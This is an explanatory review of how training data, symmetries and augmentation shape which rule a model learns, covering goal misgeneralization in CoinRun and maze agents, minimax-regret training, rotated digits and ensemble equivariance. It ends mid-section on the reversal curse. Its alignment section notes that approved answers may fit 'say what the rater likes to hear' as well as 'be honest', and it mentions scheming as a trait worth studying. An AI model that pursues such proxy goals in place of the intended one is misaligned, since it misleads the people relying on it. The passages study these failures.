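# Shaping which generalization a model adopts by building symmetries into its training data

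## Why the same training data can teach different rules

In supervised machine learning, developers collect example inputs with the right answers attached, and an optimisation procedure adjusts a computer program, the model, until its answers match. Nobody writes out the mapping from inputs to answers. Any mapping the model could learn is a rule, and the developers usually have one in mind, the intended rule. A finite set of examples rarely singles it out, because other rules give the same answers on every example in the set and different answers elsewhere. A model can learn one of these proxy rules while its training scores look perfect, as happened with a game agent that ran to the right instead of fetching the coin.

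A model's developers choose its training data, so they can try to influence which rule it learns. They can add copies of an example with some irrelevant detail changed, add near-copies whose correct answer differs, or change the proportions of the data mix. We can partly work out what these changes can achieve by counting, as a very small case shows.

Take a model that passes or fails essays. Each essay has two yes/no features, quality and length, so that (1,1) is a good long essay and (0,0) a bad short one. The makers want the grade to follow quality. Their data holds only two examples, (1,1)→1 and (0,0)→0. There are four possible inputs and hence 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. The examples fix two of the four answers, which leaves 2² = 4 rules that fit:

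| Rule: pass the essay if it is | Good and short (1,0) | Bad and long (0,1) |
|---|---|---|
| good | 1 | 0 |
| long | 0 | 1 |
| both | 0 | 0 |
| either | 1 | 1 |

Nothing in the data favours the first row over the second. The standard name for the set of rules that fit every example so far is the version space, which comes from Tom Mitchell. In the procedure in *Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977), each new example removes only the rules that conflict with it. The number of remaining rules grows very quickly with the number of features. With k yes/no features and m distinct examples, it is 2 to the power (2ᵏ − m), a count that *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues, 2020) uses for a toy problem. Seven features give 128 possible inputs, and if the answers to half of them are known, 2⁶⁴ rules remain, about 2 × 10¹⁹.

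Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied that seven-feature case. A learner that picks at random among the rules that fit the training data does no better than chance on the 64 unseen inputs. Neural networks often do much better, so they must have an inductive bias, which is everything besides the data that makes a learner arrive at some fitting rules more readily than others. In a Bayesian description, the data gives every fitting rule a likelihood of 1 and every other rule a likelihood of 0, so any preference among the fitting rules comes from the prior, meaning the probability each rule had before training.

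Mingard and colleagues measured those odds by setting a network's weights at random a hundred million times and recording which function each draw produced. Functions with short descriptions turned up exponentially more often than complicated ones. Drawing the weights from a wider distribution weakened this bias toward simplicity. Networks with the stronger and weaker bias both reached zero error on the same 64 examples, but the network with the weaker bias did significantly worse on unseen inputs when the target was simple. Both did badly on very complex targets. A bias toward simplicity therefore helps to the extent that the intended rule is simple. It cannot determine which rule a model learns in the essay example, because "good" and "long" each depend on a single feature.

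Many factors can bias which rule a large model learns. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) considers their influence an open problem in alignment, and its *Learning Theory* agenda lists the optimiser, the architecture, the order of the training data and tokenisation among them. A good score on held-out text does not show which rule a language model has learned. Reizinger et al. (2024) argue in *Position* that two language models with equivalent test loss can behave very differently, for example in how they extend a rule to new cases or respond to fine-tuning.

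### Symmetries, orbits and pairs

A symmetry of a task is a transformation of the input that leaves the correct answer unchanged. For example, reordering the goods on a supermarket checkout belt doesn't change the total. A function f is invariant to a transformation g if f(gx) = f(x), where gx is the input x after the transformation. It is equivariant if its output changes in step with the input, so that f(gx) = g f(x). The itemised receipt is equivariant because moving the milk ahead of the bread on the belt also moves it ahead on the receipt. *Recent developments in geometric machine learning* (Jegelka and Tahmasebi, 2025) treats invariance as the special case of equivariance in which the transformation has no effect on the output. The orbit of an input is the set of everything the transformations can turn it into. For milk, bread and eggs, these are the six possible orders.

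Augmentation means adding other members of an example's orbit to the training data with the same answer. For a model that prices shopping baskets, this could mean listing the same basket in several orders, each with the same total. Any two of those listings form an invariance pair, which is two examples that differ in something irrelevant and have the same answer. A sensitivity pair is two nearly identical examples with different answers, such as two baskets that match except for a second carton of milk.

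The mathematics is simplest when the transformations form a group. This means that the set includes doing nothing, that applying any two members in succession is equivalent to applying a member of the set, and that every member has an inverse that undoes it. Reorderings form a group, but rewordings of a sentence generally do not, because no fixed operation undoes "say this differently". Augmentation does not require a group, as Lyle and colleagues note, but the exact invariance of the averages below does.

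In the essay example, suppose the makers decide that length must not matter. The transformation that swaps long and short, together with doing nothing, forms a group of two. The good essays, (1,1) and (1,0), make up one orbit, and the bad essays make up the other. The data contains one essay from each orbit, so invariance determines the other two answers. A good short essay must pass because a good long one does, and a bad long essay must fail because a bad short one does. Of the four rules that fit the data, only "pass it if it is good" is left.

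### Averaging over the copies

Training works by reducing a loss ℓ, a number that measures how far the model's output lies from the correct answer. With augmentation by a finite group G, the quantity to reduce is the loss averaged over all copies of all n examples:

(1/n) Σᵢ (1/|G|) Σ_g ℓ(f(gxᵢ), yᵢ)

Here |G| is the number of transformations in the group and yᵢ is the answer to example xᵢ. Practitioners usually apply a new random transformation to each example at each training step rather than generate every copy. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (Chen, Dobriban and Lee, 2019) shows that, on average, each such step follows the gradient of this same loss.

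The alternative is to leave the data alone and average the model's outputs:

f̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g f(gx)

This averaged predictor is invariant for any f. For a transformed input hx, the sum runs over f(ghx). As g ranges over the whole group, so does gh, so the sum has the same terms in a different order.

Averaging of this kind cannot raise the expected loss, provided that three conditions hold. The loss must be convex in the model's output, as squared error is. For a convex function, the value at an average is never more than the average of the values (Jensen's inequality), so for any single example

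ℓ(f̄(x), y) ≤ (1/|G|) Σ_g ℓ(f(gx), y)

Suppose the right answer is 1, and the model outputs 0.9 for the long version of an essay and 0.5 for the short one. The squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. Averaging the two outputs first gives 0.7, which has a squared error of 0.09.

Taking the expectation of both sides over the data turns the right-hand side into an average of the model's expected losses on transformed inputs, one for each g. If (gx, y) has the same distribution as (x, y), each of these equals the model's ordinary expected loss, so the expected loss of f̄ is at most that of f. This last step uses the other two conditions. The correct answer must be the same throughout an orbit, and the distribution of inputs must also respect the symmetry. *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) describes this second condition as treating every point in an orbit equally.

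Each condition is needed. Mirror images violate the condition on labels for a program that reads letters, because the mirror image of b is d, and an averaged predictor would have to treat the two alike. The condition on the distribution is easier to overlook. Suppose that 99 in 100 good essays are long, and that a model outputs 1 for good long essays and 0 for good short ones. Its expected squared error on good essays is 0.01, while the averaged predictor outputs 0.5 for all of them, for an error of 0.25. Lyle and colleagues give a counterexample of the same form. Averaging does cut the error on the rare good short essays from 1 to 0.25, so whether it does harm depends on which essays one cares about. Convexity also matters. If an output above one half means pass and one below means fail, a model that outputs 0.6 on three copies of a good essay and 0 on a fourth is right on three of the four,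 but its average, 0.45, is wrong on all four.

When the conditions do hold, Elesedy and Zaidi (2021) proved in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* that the gain is non-zero for linear models whose target has the symmetry. Chen and colleagues show that when the symmetry is only approximate, averaging still lowers the variance of an estimate but adds a bias that grows with the distance between the data and its transformed copies, so the net effect can be helpful or harmful. Most symmetries proposed for language are approximate.

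Augmenting the data is not always equivalent to averaging the outputs. The two are equivalent for estimators that are linear in the data, which *Data Augmentation* (Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka, 2026) analyses. For these estimators, a small random sample of transformations brings the full statistical benefit, and the sample need not grow with the group. But if the class of functions is rich enough, only the whole group guarantees exact invariance. For deep networks, even the whole group does not guarantee it. Lyle and colleagues prove that augmentation yields an invariant model when the model is linear and the loss strictly convex, but note that deep learning usually meets neither condition. It is therefore an empirical question whether a symmetry shown for some examples carries over to others.

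Inductive bias also affects which symmetries a model can learn from few examples. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer, the architecture behind current language models, to classify three-dimensional shapes given as clouds of points. On a synthetic set of shapes, a few augmented copies per shape were enough for the model to handle changes that preserve angles, such as rotation, shifting and rescaling. Changes that distort angles needed many more copies, and accuracy was still lower. Judging from the trained models, rotation may be easier to learn because a transformer's attention scores compare points in pairs, much as an inner product does, and inner products do not change when the whole cloud rotates.

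### What a transformation can separate

A transformation separates two rules only if they disagree on some transformed training example. If both rules fit the original examples and also give the required answer on every transformed copy, they fit the augmented data equally well, and inductive bias still determines which one the model learns. For example, adding a thousand copies of each essay in different typefaces would not separate "good" from "long", because the typeface affects neither quality nor length.

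Suppose the essays have a third feature, tone, with 1 for confident and 0 for hesitant, and that tone happens to match quality in the data. The examples are now (1,1,1)→1 and (0,0,0)→0. There are eight possible inputs and 256 rules, of which 2⁶ = 64 fit the data. If we again require invariance to length, the eight inputs fall into four orbits. The data determines the output for two of them, which leaves 2² = 4 rules: pass the essay if it is good, if it is confident, if it is both, or if it is either. The requirement removes every rule that depends on length, but it leaves rules that depend on tone, a proxy that nobody thought of.

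That count assumes that the model is invariant to length everywhere, but augmentation enforces this only on the training essays. Flipping the length of the two training essays produces two new examples, (1,0,1)→1 and (0,1,0)→0, so the data now covers four of the eight inputs and 2⁴ = 16 rules still fit. Twelve of them ignore length on the training essays but use it on some essay whose tone and quality differ. Only the model's own bias can keep it from learning one of those twelve.

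Two more examples can narrow the four rules that ignore length to one. A bad but confident essay that fails forms a sensitivity pair with the good confident essay already in the data, and it rules out "confident" and "either". A good but hesitant essay that passes then rules out "both". Someone can write these examples on purpose only if they already suspect that the model might rely on tone. Without that foresight, they can draw essays from a source where good writing is sometimes hesitant and bad writing is sometimes confident. Getting both examples this way takes luck or a broad source.

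### Alignment training as data shaping

Alignment, in the narrow sense, is the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what people want. *You Are What You Eat*, a position paper by Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), observes that most current alignment methods work through the training data. Instruction tuning trains a model on requests paired with good responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards the outputs that people prefer, and Constitutional AI derives much of the training signal from a written list of principles. The paper argues that all of these methods change the distribution of examples the model is trained on, and so shape the rule it learns only indirectly. If that is right, they have the same problem as the essay grader, because a set of approved answers may fit "be honest" and "say what the rater likes to hear" equally well.

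The paper goes further and argues that a proxy can win even when the data does tell it apart from the intended rule. The support comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics. Let the proxy cost d more in loss per example than the intended rule, and let it be simpler by an amount c on the theory's measure of complexity. After n examples the log-odds in favour of the proxy are roughly

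c · log n − d · n

and the proxy stays ahead as long as n / log n is below c/d. With c = 10 and d = 0.01, figures chosen only for illustration, that lasts for about 9,100 examples. Suppose the loss gap arises because 1 example in 100 separates the two rules. Raise the share to 1 in 10, hold c fixed, and the crossover comes at about 650. In both cases the proxy has met somewhat under a hundred separating examples by then, so on this formula their number matters more than their share. With no separating examples at all, d is zero and the proxy's lead grows with n. More ambiguous data then makes matters worse.

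The formula describes an idealised Bayesian learner with large n, and neural networks do not train that way. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite one experiment, on transformers learning linear regression, in which training first approached a simpler solution and later moved to a more complex one, as the theory would suggest. This result is encouraging, but it is limited evidence. They also respond to the objection that machine learning has done well by trial and error without any such theory. They compare it to steam engines, which engineers tinkered with successfully until rising pressures caused fatal accidents and thermodynamics became necessary. The analogy is a fair warning, but it does not show how close machine learning is to a similar danger.

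Daniel Tan's undated agenda, *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization*, proposes to start by measuring which of several policies with similar loss a language model learns by default, a tendency it calls "generalization propensity". The plan is to pair a narrow training signal with a test of some broader trait, do this for many traits, and then see which changes to training shift the results. Candidate changes include filtering the pretraining data and training a model towards a particular character. In replies on the forum version, Tan explains that the agenda avoids the term "inductive bias" because it aims for an empirical science of high-level traits such as scheming. Tan also suspects that a model's starting state matters, because a policy that can reuse existing circuitry should be easier to learn. The counting above leaves this out by treating "good" and "long" as equals, which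 they may not be for a model already trained on a large part of the internet.

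## A game agent that ran to the right instead of fetching the coin

In CoinRun, a simple video game, the rules "run to the right" and "fetch the coin" fit the training data equally well, but the wrong rule, running to the right, seems to be easier to learn. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* describes CoinRun as a platform game in the style of Sonic, for which a program can generate any number of levels. A character has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a single coin at the end of the level. The level ends when the character dies by touching an obstacle, when it takes the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. The coin is the only source of reward.

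The player is an agent that learns by reinforcement. It tries moves without being told the right one for each screen, and training makes the moves that led to reward more likely. The agent ends up with a policy, which is a rule that maps the picture on the screen to a move. The intended policy is "go to the coin", but the coin is always at the right-hand end, so "go right" earns the same reward in every level.

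In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022, first circulated in 2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 such levels and then tested it on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still dodged the monsters and reached the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but earns little reward because it acts as if it were pursuing a different goal. An agent that dies or gets stuck shows a failure of capability instead. "Goal" here describes behaviour and implies nothing about what goes on inside the network. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines the term formally by comparing the probability of the agent's path under a mixture of goal-seeking agents with its probability under a mixture of arbitrary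 policies. If reward is low and the first probability is higher on average, the agent has misgeneralized its goal. In a small grid world where both could be computed, a path to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-seeking agent, while a path that wandered after the starting point changed had a probability of 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so the diagnosis for CoinRun is based on observing the agent's behaviour.

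### How much variation was enough

An agent that runs right will bump into some coins by accident, so the number of coins it collects overstates how well it has learned the intended rule. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would miss the coin if it couldn't see it. The agent trained on the fixed-coin levels missed somewhat fewer coins than that, so it may have been weakly attracted to the coin.

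They then trained a series of agents, placing the coin at random in a different share of the levels for each. Doing this in only 2% of levels, or about 2,000 in 100,000, greatly reduced misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. The original levels also varied in layout and obstacles, but going right earned full reward in all of them.

The agent learned another proxy besides "go right". The training method uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic gave high values to screens at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. To test which feature mattered to the actor, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. If the actor had learned to go to the wall, it should have stopped there. Instead, it went through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, although the critic's estimate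 was highest just before the wall. So at least three rules fit the training levels (go to the coin, go to the wall, go right), and the actor and critic had learned different wrong ones.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with another training algorithm and a pool of about a hundred million levels. The agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level earned almost the same reward on the test levels whether or not the coin was visible, so it probably got coins only by accident. Recordings on *coinrun videos*, a page that accompanies the paper, show it reaching the end of the level and staying there until time runs out. Using a thousand times as many levels had not helped, as one would expect when none of them distinguishes fetching the coin from running to the right.

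Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could lie from the end of the level, whereas the earlier experiment varied how often it moved. Agents trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level fetched coins from anywhere in the level at test time, even though they had never seen one in the left four fifths. But the positions came in steps of a tenth of the level's length, so that range holds only three of them if both ends count. The coin was therefore short of the end in roughly two thirds of the training levels, a far larger share than 2%. Neither experiment shows whether moving the coin a short distance in a small share of levels would be enough.

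A narrow range of positions did not work as well in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it went to that corner wherever they later put the cheese. They then trained more agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner, making the region larger for each successive agent. The agents got better at mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, possibly because the proxy reduces reward less in the maze than in CoinRun. A maze agent that heads for the corner and looks for cheese when it gets close loses little time, while a CoinRun agent that passes the coin and stays at the wall gets no reward. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

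### Why moving the coin works

A coin is worth 10 points wherever it lies, but moving it can change which moves are correct. If the coin is behind the character, for example, the agent should go left. Moving the coin is therefore a symmetry of the reward but not of the agent's moves, so two levels that differ only in the coin's position form a sensitivity pair. An agent that ignores the coin makes the same moves in both levels. This is why random placement works against both "go right" and "go to the wall", without anyone having to find out which one the agent would have learned.

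Randomizing the target's position does nothing about proxies that move along with the target. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that already appeared in random places. They then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had followed colour more than shape.

Unusually, the designers of the coin experiment knew that the coin's location was irrelevant and could change it freely in the program that generates the levels. The game also detects whether the character has touched the coin, so the reward is correct in every new level without anyone judging the agent's moves. An essay grader has no such automatic check, so somebody must mark each new essay. Shah and colleagues think the main difficulty is anticipating which kinds of variation will matter. They imagine a scheduling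 assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, when no one thought to vary whether there was a pandemic in the training data. It learned to book restaurant tables for a user's meetings with friends, and it keeps doing so during the pandemic, when the user would prefer video calls.

Two later studies each try to do without one of these advantages.

### New levels without rewards

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) assumed that the agent can look at levels where the coin has been moved but gets no reward there. They first trained their agent on ordinary levels. It then explored 50 levels with moved coins, mostly by moving right, and saved the images from the first 50 time steps of each. An algorithm compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions. One turned out to correspond to reaching the right-hand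 end of the level, and the other to getting the coin.

One yes/no answer is enough to choose between the two remaining candidate reward functions. A person can look at two images, one typical of a high score under each function, and pick the one that shows success. The agent then trained for another 100,000 time steps on the chosen function. A "prudent" version of the agent needed no human answer and maximised the average of the two functions instead. The baseline was a simple program that ignores the coin and cycles through moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right.

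| Player | Levels in which it got the coin | Percentage points above the coin-ignoring program |
|---|---|---|
| Coin-ignoring program | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent agent, no human answer | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| Agent with one human answer | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The first row is the baseline for the others. A program that cannot detect the coin succeeds nearly as often as the standard agent, so the agent's 59% success rate is weak evidence that it partly learned the goal. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the standard agent's small lead may come from avoiding monsters and holes, and they show it jumping against the right wall with the coin visible behind it. In the same situation, their own agent went back for the coin.

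The gain from one answer is large, but 71.70% is hard to interpret because the study has no comparison agent given the true rewards on the new levels. The algorithm is also proprietary, so outsiders cannot see how it arrived at two candidates or how often the intended goal would be among them, which is necessary for a human answer to be useful. The study covers one game, so its conclusion that the method could grow into a full solution to goal misgeneralization goes well beyond its evidence.

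### Searching for the levels where the goals part

Designers who do not know the proxy may still have a generator that occasionally produces a level where the proxy fails. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how rare such levels can be before training fails to separate the goals. They call a level "distinguishing" if some policy optimal for the proxy does badly on the true goal there.

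Suppose a share α of the training levels are distinguishing levels, and rewards are scaled so that the total for a level lies between 0 and 1. A policy can pursue the proxy on every level and lose nothing on the other levels. It loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α, or 0.01 if 1 level in 100 is distinguishing. Real training stops within some small ε of the best possible average reward, so if α ≤ ε, it can end with this policy. Whether it does depends on inductive bias, which the theorem doesn't cover.

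The alternative is to judge a policy by the levels on which it does worst. The regret of a policy π on a level θ is its shortfall from the best achievable return:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here V is the expected return under the true goal. Minimax regret training tries to minimize a policy's largest expected regret, while an adversary chooses levels to make that regret large. A proxy policy that loses 0.01 on average may lose a full point on the levels the adversary picks. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle act optimally on each one, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is at most ε has an expected regret of at most ε on any mix of levels from the same space, including any it encounters after training.

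The experiments used three grid mazes with a mouse. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse was rewarded for opening chests with keys, but most training levels had plenty of chests, so collecting as many keys as possible worked nearly as well. Ordinary training, which samples levels at random, needed about 10% distinguishing levels in the corner and chest mazes but only about 1% in the dish maze, so the amount needed depends on the environment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that the earlier CoinRun experiment found 2% sufficient but tested no smaller share above zero. Training for much longer made only a slight difference in the dish maze, even though the agent met many more distinguishing levels. The Bayesian formula for a proxy's lead would suggest a bigger effect, because in that formula the number of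 distinguishing levels matters more than their share.

Choosing levels by regret reduced the share of distinguishing levels needed. In the corner maze, every regret-based method learned the intended goal with 1% distinguishing levels, and some did with fewer. The simpler method stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. A more flexible method also edits stored levels to make similar ones. With exact regret values, the flexible method worked in all three mazes at every positive share tested, down to 1 level in 100,000. The agent still trains on many distinguishing levels, but they don't need to be common in the original supply. When the supply had none, the method succeeded only if its edits could create them.

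Exact regret is seldom available because it requires knowing the best achievable return on each level. The practical estimate is the agent's highest return so far on a level minus its recent average there. If the agent has never done well on the level, the estimate is too low and the adversary has no incentive to pick it. In the maze with chests, the agent rarely got good returns by chance on distinguishing levels, and the flexible adversary using estimated regret did worse than random sampling.

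So the designers don't need to know the proxy, but someone has to supply a range of levels, or of edits to levels, that includes cases where the proxy fails. The method also assumes that the reward is correct in those cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a reward function may be wrong in such rare cases, and an adversary that seeks them out would then train the agent on the errors.

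## Whether a symmetry shown for some examples carries over: rotated digits and reversed facts

Randomizing the coin's position worked in CoinRun because a program could move the coin in any level. Developers often have less control and can show a symmetry for only some of their examples. The other examples then have partial orbits, meaning that some of their versions are missing from the training data. If a model applied the symmetry to those examples too, developers could teach the symmetry on examples that are easy to vary and rely on it for the rest. Researchers have tested this with rotated digits and reversed facts, and in both cases models trained in the ordinary way mostly failed to extend the symmetry to the other examples.

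### A digit that is never upright in training

Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, compare the problem to a child who can turn a toy around and see it from every side, but sees heavy furniture in only a few positions. They rotated each image in MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, to eight angles 45 degrees apart. They then removed the upright copies of one digit, say 5, from the training data. The other nine digits kept all eight poses, so the training data covered 79 of the 80 combinations of digit and pose.

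Perin and Deny trained three kinds of network. A multilayer perceptron connects every pixel to every unit in its first layer, a convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and relates them by attention. All three did about as well on new images from the 79 combinations as on the training images, but considerably worse on upright images of the withheld digit. Perin and Deny repeated this with each of the ten digits withheld in turn.

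Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help, even though networks sometimes switch to a general rule long after they have fitted their training examples (known as grokking). Using more angles helped, and with enough of them the networks classified the missing pose correctly.

At least two rules fit the training data: "ignore rotation" and "ignore rotation, except for upright 5s". The essay example had the same ambiguity, since some rules ignored length on the training essays but used it on others. An ordinary test set also lacks upright 5s, so it cannot show which rule a network has learned. Testing on the withheld upright digits is a little unfair for 6 and 9, though. When upright 6s are withheld, the training data still contains upside-down 9s labeled 9, which look much like upright 6s.

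### Why more angles help

Perin and Deny explain these results with a theory of very wide networks. Under a standard scaling of the weights, training a network becomes equivalent to kernel regression as its layers become infinitely wide. A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. Kernel regression predicts the answer for a new input from its similarities to the training inputs, weighted so that the predictions fit the training answers. In this limit, the architecture fixes the kernel, called the "neural tangent kernel", before training starts.

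Take one image of a 5 and one of a 3, each in N poses, and label the 5s +1 and the 3s −1. Arrange the 2N images in a circle so that the two digits alternate, and record the similarity of every pair in a matrix K. Suppose that the similarity of two images depends only on how many steps apart they are on the circle. Each row of K is then the row above it shifted by one place, so K is circulant.

A discrete Fourier transform splits a circulant matrix into frequencies, each with an eigenvalue λ that measures its strength. The labels +1, −1, +1, −1 change sign at every step, so they form the highest frequency. Its eigenvalue, λ_N, equals an image's total similarity to its own class (itself included) minus its total similarity to the other class. If one image is missing from the training data, the error of the prediction for it is

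ε = (1/λ_N) / ⟨1/λ⟩

where ⟨1/λ⟩ is the average of 1/λ over all frequencies. This follows from a standard result in kernel regression, that the error on a left-out point i is (K⁻¹y)ᵢ / (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ, where y is the list of labels. Because y is an eigenvector of K, K⁻¹y equals y/λ_N. The diagonal entries of K⁻¹ all equal ⟨1/λ⟩. An error below 1 puts the prediction on the correct side of zero.

The smallest case has two poses per digit. Let s be the similarity between the two poses of one digit, and d the similarity between any 5 and any 3. The eigenvalues are 1 + s + 2d, 1 − s (twice) and 1 + s − 2d, the last of which is λ_N. With values chosen only for illustration, the prediction for a missing 5, which should be +1, comes out as follows:

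| Similarity of the two poses (s) | Similarity of the two digits (d) | Error | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.51 | −1.51 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

In the first row, the missing 5 looks more like the 3s than like the other 5, and the prediction is wrong. Making the digits less alike corrects it by a narrow margin, and making the two poses more alike gives a comfortable margin. Using more angles has much the same effect as making the poses more alike, because neighbouring poses become more similar. Perin and Deny summarise the two influences as the separation between classes and the density of the orbits. Although the 3 appears in every pose, this doesn't teach the model about rotation, because the images of the 3 affect the prediction only through their similarity to the other images.

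Real digits do not alternate evenly around a circle, so Perin and Deny averaged the similarity matrix along its diagonals to make it circulant, a step they acknowledge has no justification in advance. For many pairs of digits, the resulting error estimates agreed well with exact kernel calculations for perceptrons and for one type of convolutional network. They also extended the theory to ten digits, with 13 original images of each. The predicted accuracy and that of a normally trained perceptron both rose gradually with the number of angles, without the sudden jump one might expect if the network had learned the rotational symmetry.

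Building a symmetry into the architecture works much better. If a convolutional network averages its last layer over all positions, its kernel has the same values for every shifted copy of an image. Some eigenvalues are then zero, which makes ⟨1/λ⟩ infinite and the error zero. When Perin and Deny withheld one position of a shifted digit, this network's error was zero to numerical precision. A convolutional network without the averaging step did not generalize well, although its filters also slide across the image.

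Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that their architecture lacks. That seems right for a fixed kernel, but many networks change their internal measure of similarity as they train. Perin and Deny accept that they cannot rule out success in such networks, or with other datasets and ways of setting the initial weights. Their result also clarifies the bias toward simplicity that Mingard and colleagues measured. "Ignore rotation" is short to state, but a bias toward smooth functions does not favour it. An upside-down 4 may look more like a 6 than like an upright 4, so the rule is not a smooth function of the pixels.

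### Completing every orbit

A missing pose matters less if developers can add it to the training data. In *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, Gerken and Kessel (2024) studied full augmentation, in which every training example appears in every version. They used a deep ensemble, training many copies of a network from different random starting weights and averaging their outputs. They proved that for infinitely wide networks, this average is exactly equivariant at every stage of training and on every input, including inputs unlike the training data, although the individual networks generally are not.

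One of their tests used a 5 × 5 grid of magnetic spins, whose energy stays the same when the grid turns by 90 degrees. On inputs far from the training data, the predicted energy varied across the four rotations by about 82% of a typical energy for individual networks and 0.8% for the largest ensembles of the widest networks. In another test, they trained networks on pictures of clothing in 16 rotations and tested them on handwritten digits. On average, an ensemble of 100 networks gave the same answer as for the unrotated image on 15.2 of the 16 rotations, compared with 12.8 for augmentation without an ensemble.

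Nordenfors and Flinth (2024) showed in *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* that the result does not depend on infinite width. Their proof covers ordinary training with randomly chosen transformations. It relies mainly on the starting weights being balanced, so that for every network that favors one orientation, an equally likely network favors another in the same way. Training on symmetric data preserves this balance, so the tendencies cancel when the networks' outputs are averaged.

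The proof requires an architecture without a built-in preference for any orientation. Nordenfors and Flinth compared ensembles of 1,000 small convolutional networks with symmetric and lopsided filters, training both on digits rotated by quarter turns. They then tested the ensembles on photographs of objects, a kind of image absent from training. The ensemble with symmetric filters gave the same answer for an average of 3.89 out of four rotations, compared with 3.66 for lopsided filters with ordinary starting weights. The theory does not fully explain why even the lopsided ensemble was close to invariant.

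These theorems do not contradict the experiment with the missing 5, because they assume that every training image appears in all its poses, and removing the upright 5s breaks that assumption. Equivariance also does not guarantee accuracy. The theorems hold even for an untrained ensemble, which gives consistent answers across rotations but has not learned to recognize digits.

Full augmentation can also make a model worse on the inputs it will normally get. The earlier argument for averaging assumed that every version of an input is equally common, which is often untrue of real data. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, measure this mismatch, known as distributional symmetry breaking, by randomly rotating half of a dataset and training a classifier to tell the two halves apart. An accuracy of 50% means the classifier found no preferred orientation. For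 MNIST with quarter turns, it reached 87.5%, the highest score possible because a random quarter turn leaves one in four of the rotated images upright.

Lawrence and colleagues then trained models with and without random rotations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MNIST and on ModelNet40, a set of three-dimensional shapes from 40 object categories.

| Training data | Test data | MNIST | ModelNet40 |
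|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 98.89 | 78.65 |
| Rotated | Original | 96.56 | 62.75 |
| Original | Rotated | 40.41 | 16.48 |
| Rotated | Rotated | 96.35 | 61.89 |

On ModelNet40, augmentation lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on objects in their usual orientation and raised it by 45 on rotated ones. Rotating an object doesn't change what it is, but its orientation can still help identify it. As with the rare good short essays, whether to give up that evidence depends on which inputs one cares about.

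Lawrence and colleagues also analysed linear regression in which the true answer depends only on invariant features. Suppose there are n examples and d features, of which d₀ are invariant, and the noise in the answers has variance σ². With comfortably more examples than features and no penalty on large weights, augmentation always reduces the expected error, from σ²d/(n − d − 1) to σ²d₀/(n − d₀ − 1). For 100 examples, 50 features and 10 invariant features, the error falls from about 1.02σ² to 0.11σ².

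Augmentation can do harm when there are more features than examples. A feature that changes under the transformation may correlate strongly with an invariant feature that the answer depends on. The model can then use the changing feature as indirect evidence about the invariant one, and augmentation removes that evidence. Large neural networks often have more parameters than examples, so this case may be the more relevant one.

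Augmentation can still help when the data has a preferred orientation. In QM9, a set of small molecules, the classifier told original from rotated molecules 97.6% of the time, yet augmentation improved predictions of nearly all the chemical properties. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that small groups of atoms may point in many directions even when whole molecules are aligned. The classifier did much worse on such groups, which fits the suggestion but does not establish it.

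One of their datasets describes crystals as text lists of atoms. The order of the atoms doesn't change which crystal a list describes, but the researchers who built the dataset had found that shuffling the lists made a language model worse at generating new crystals. A classifier could tell shuffled lists from original ones 95% of the time, so the original lists evidently followed ordering conventions that the language model could use.

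### Facts learned in one direction

If "A is B" identifies A and B as the same person or thing, then "B is A" is also true. But a language model that predicts text from left to right has to produce B after A in the first case and A after B in the second. The reversal curse, which Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Reversal Curse*, is the failure of a model trained on one direction to answer in the other.

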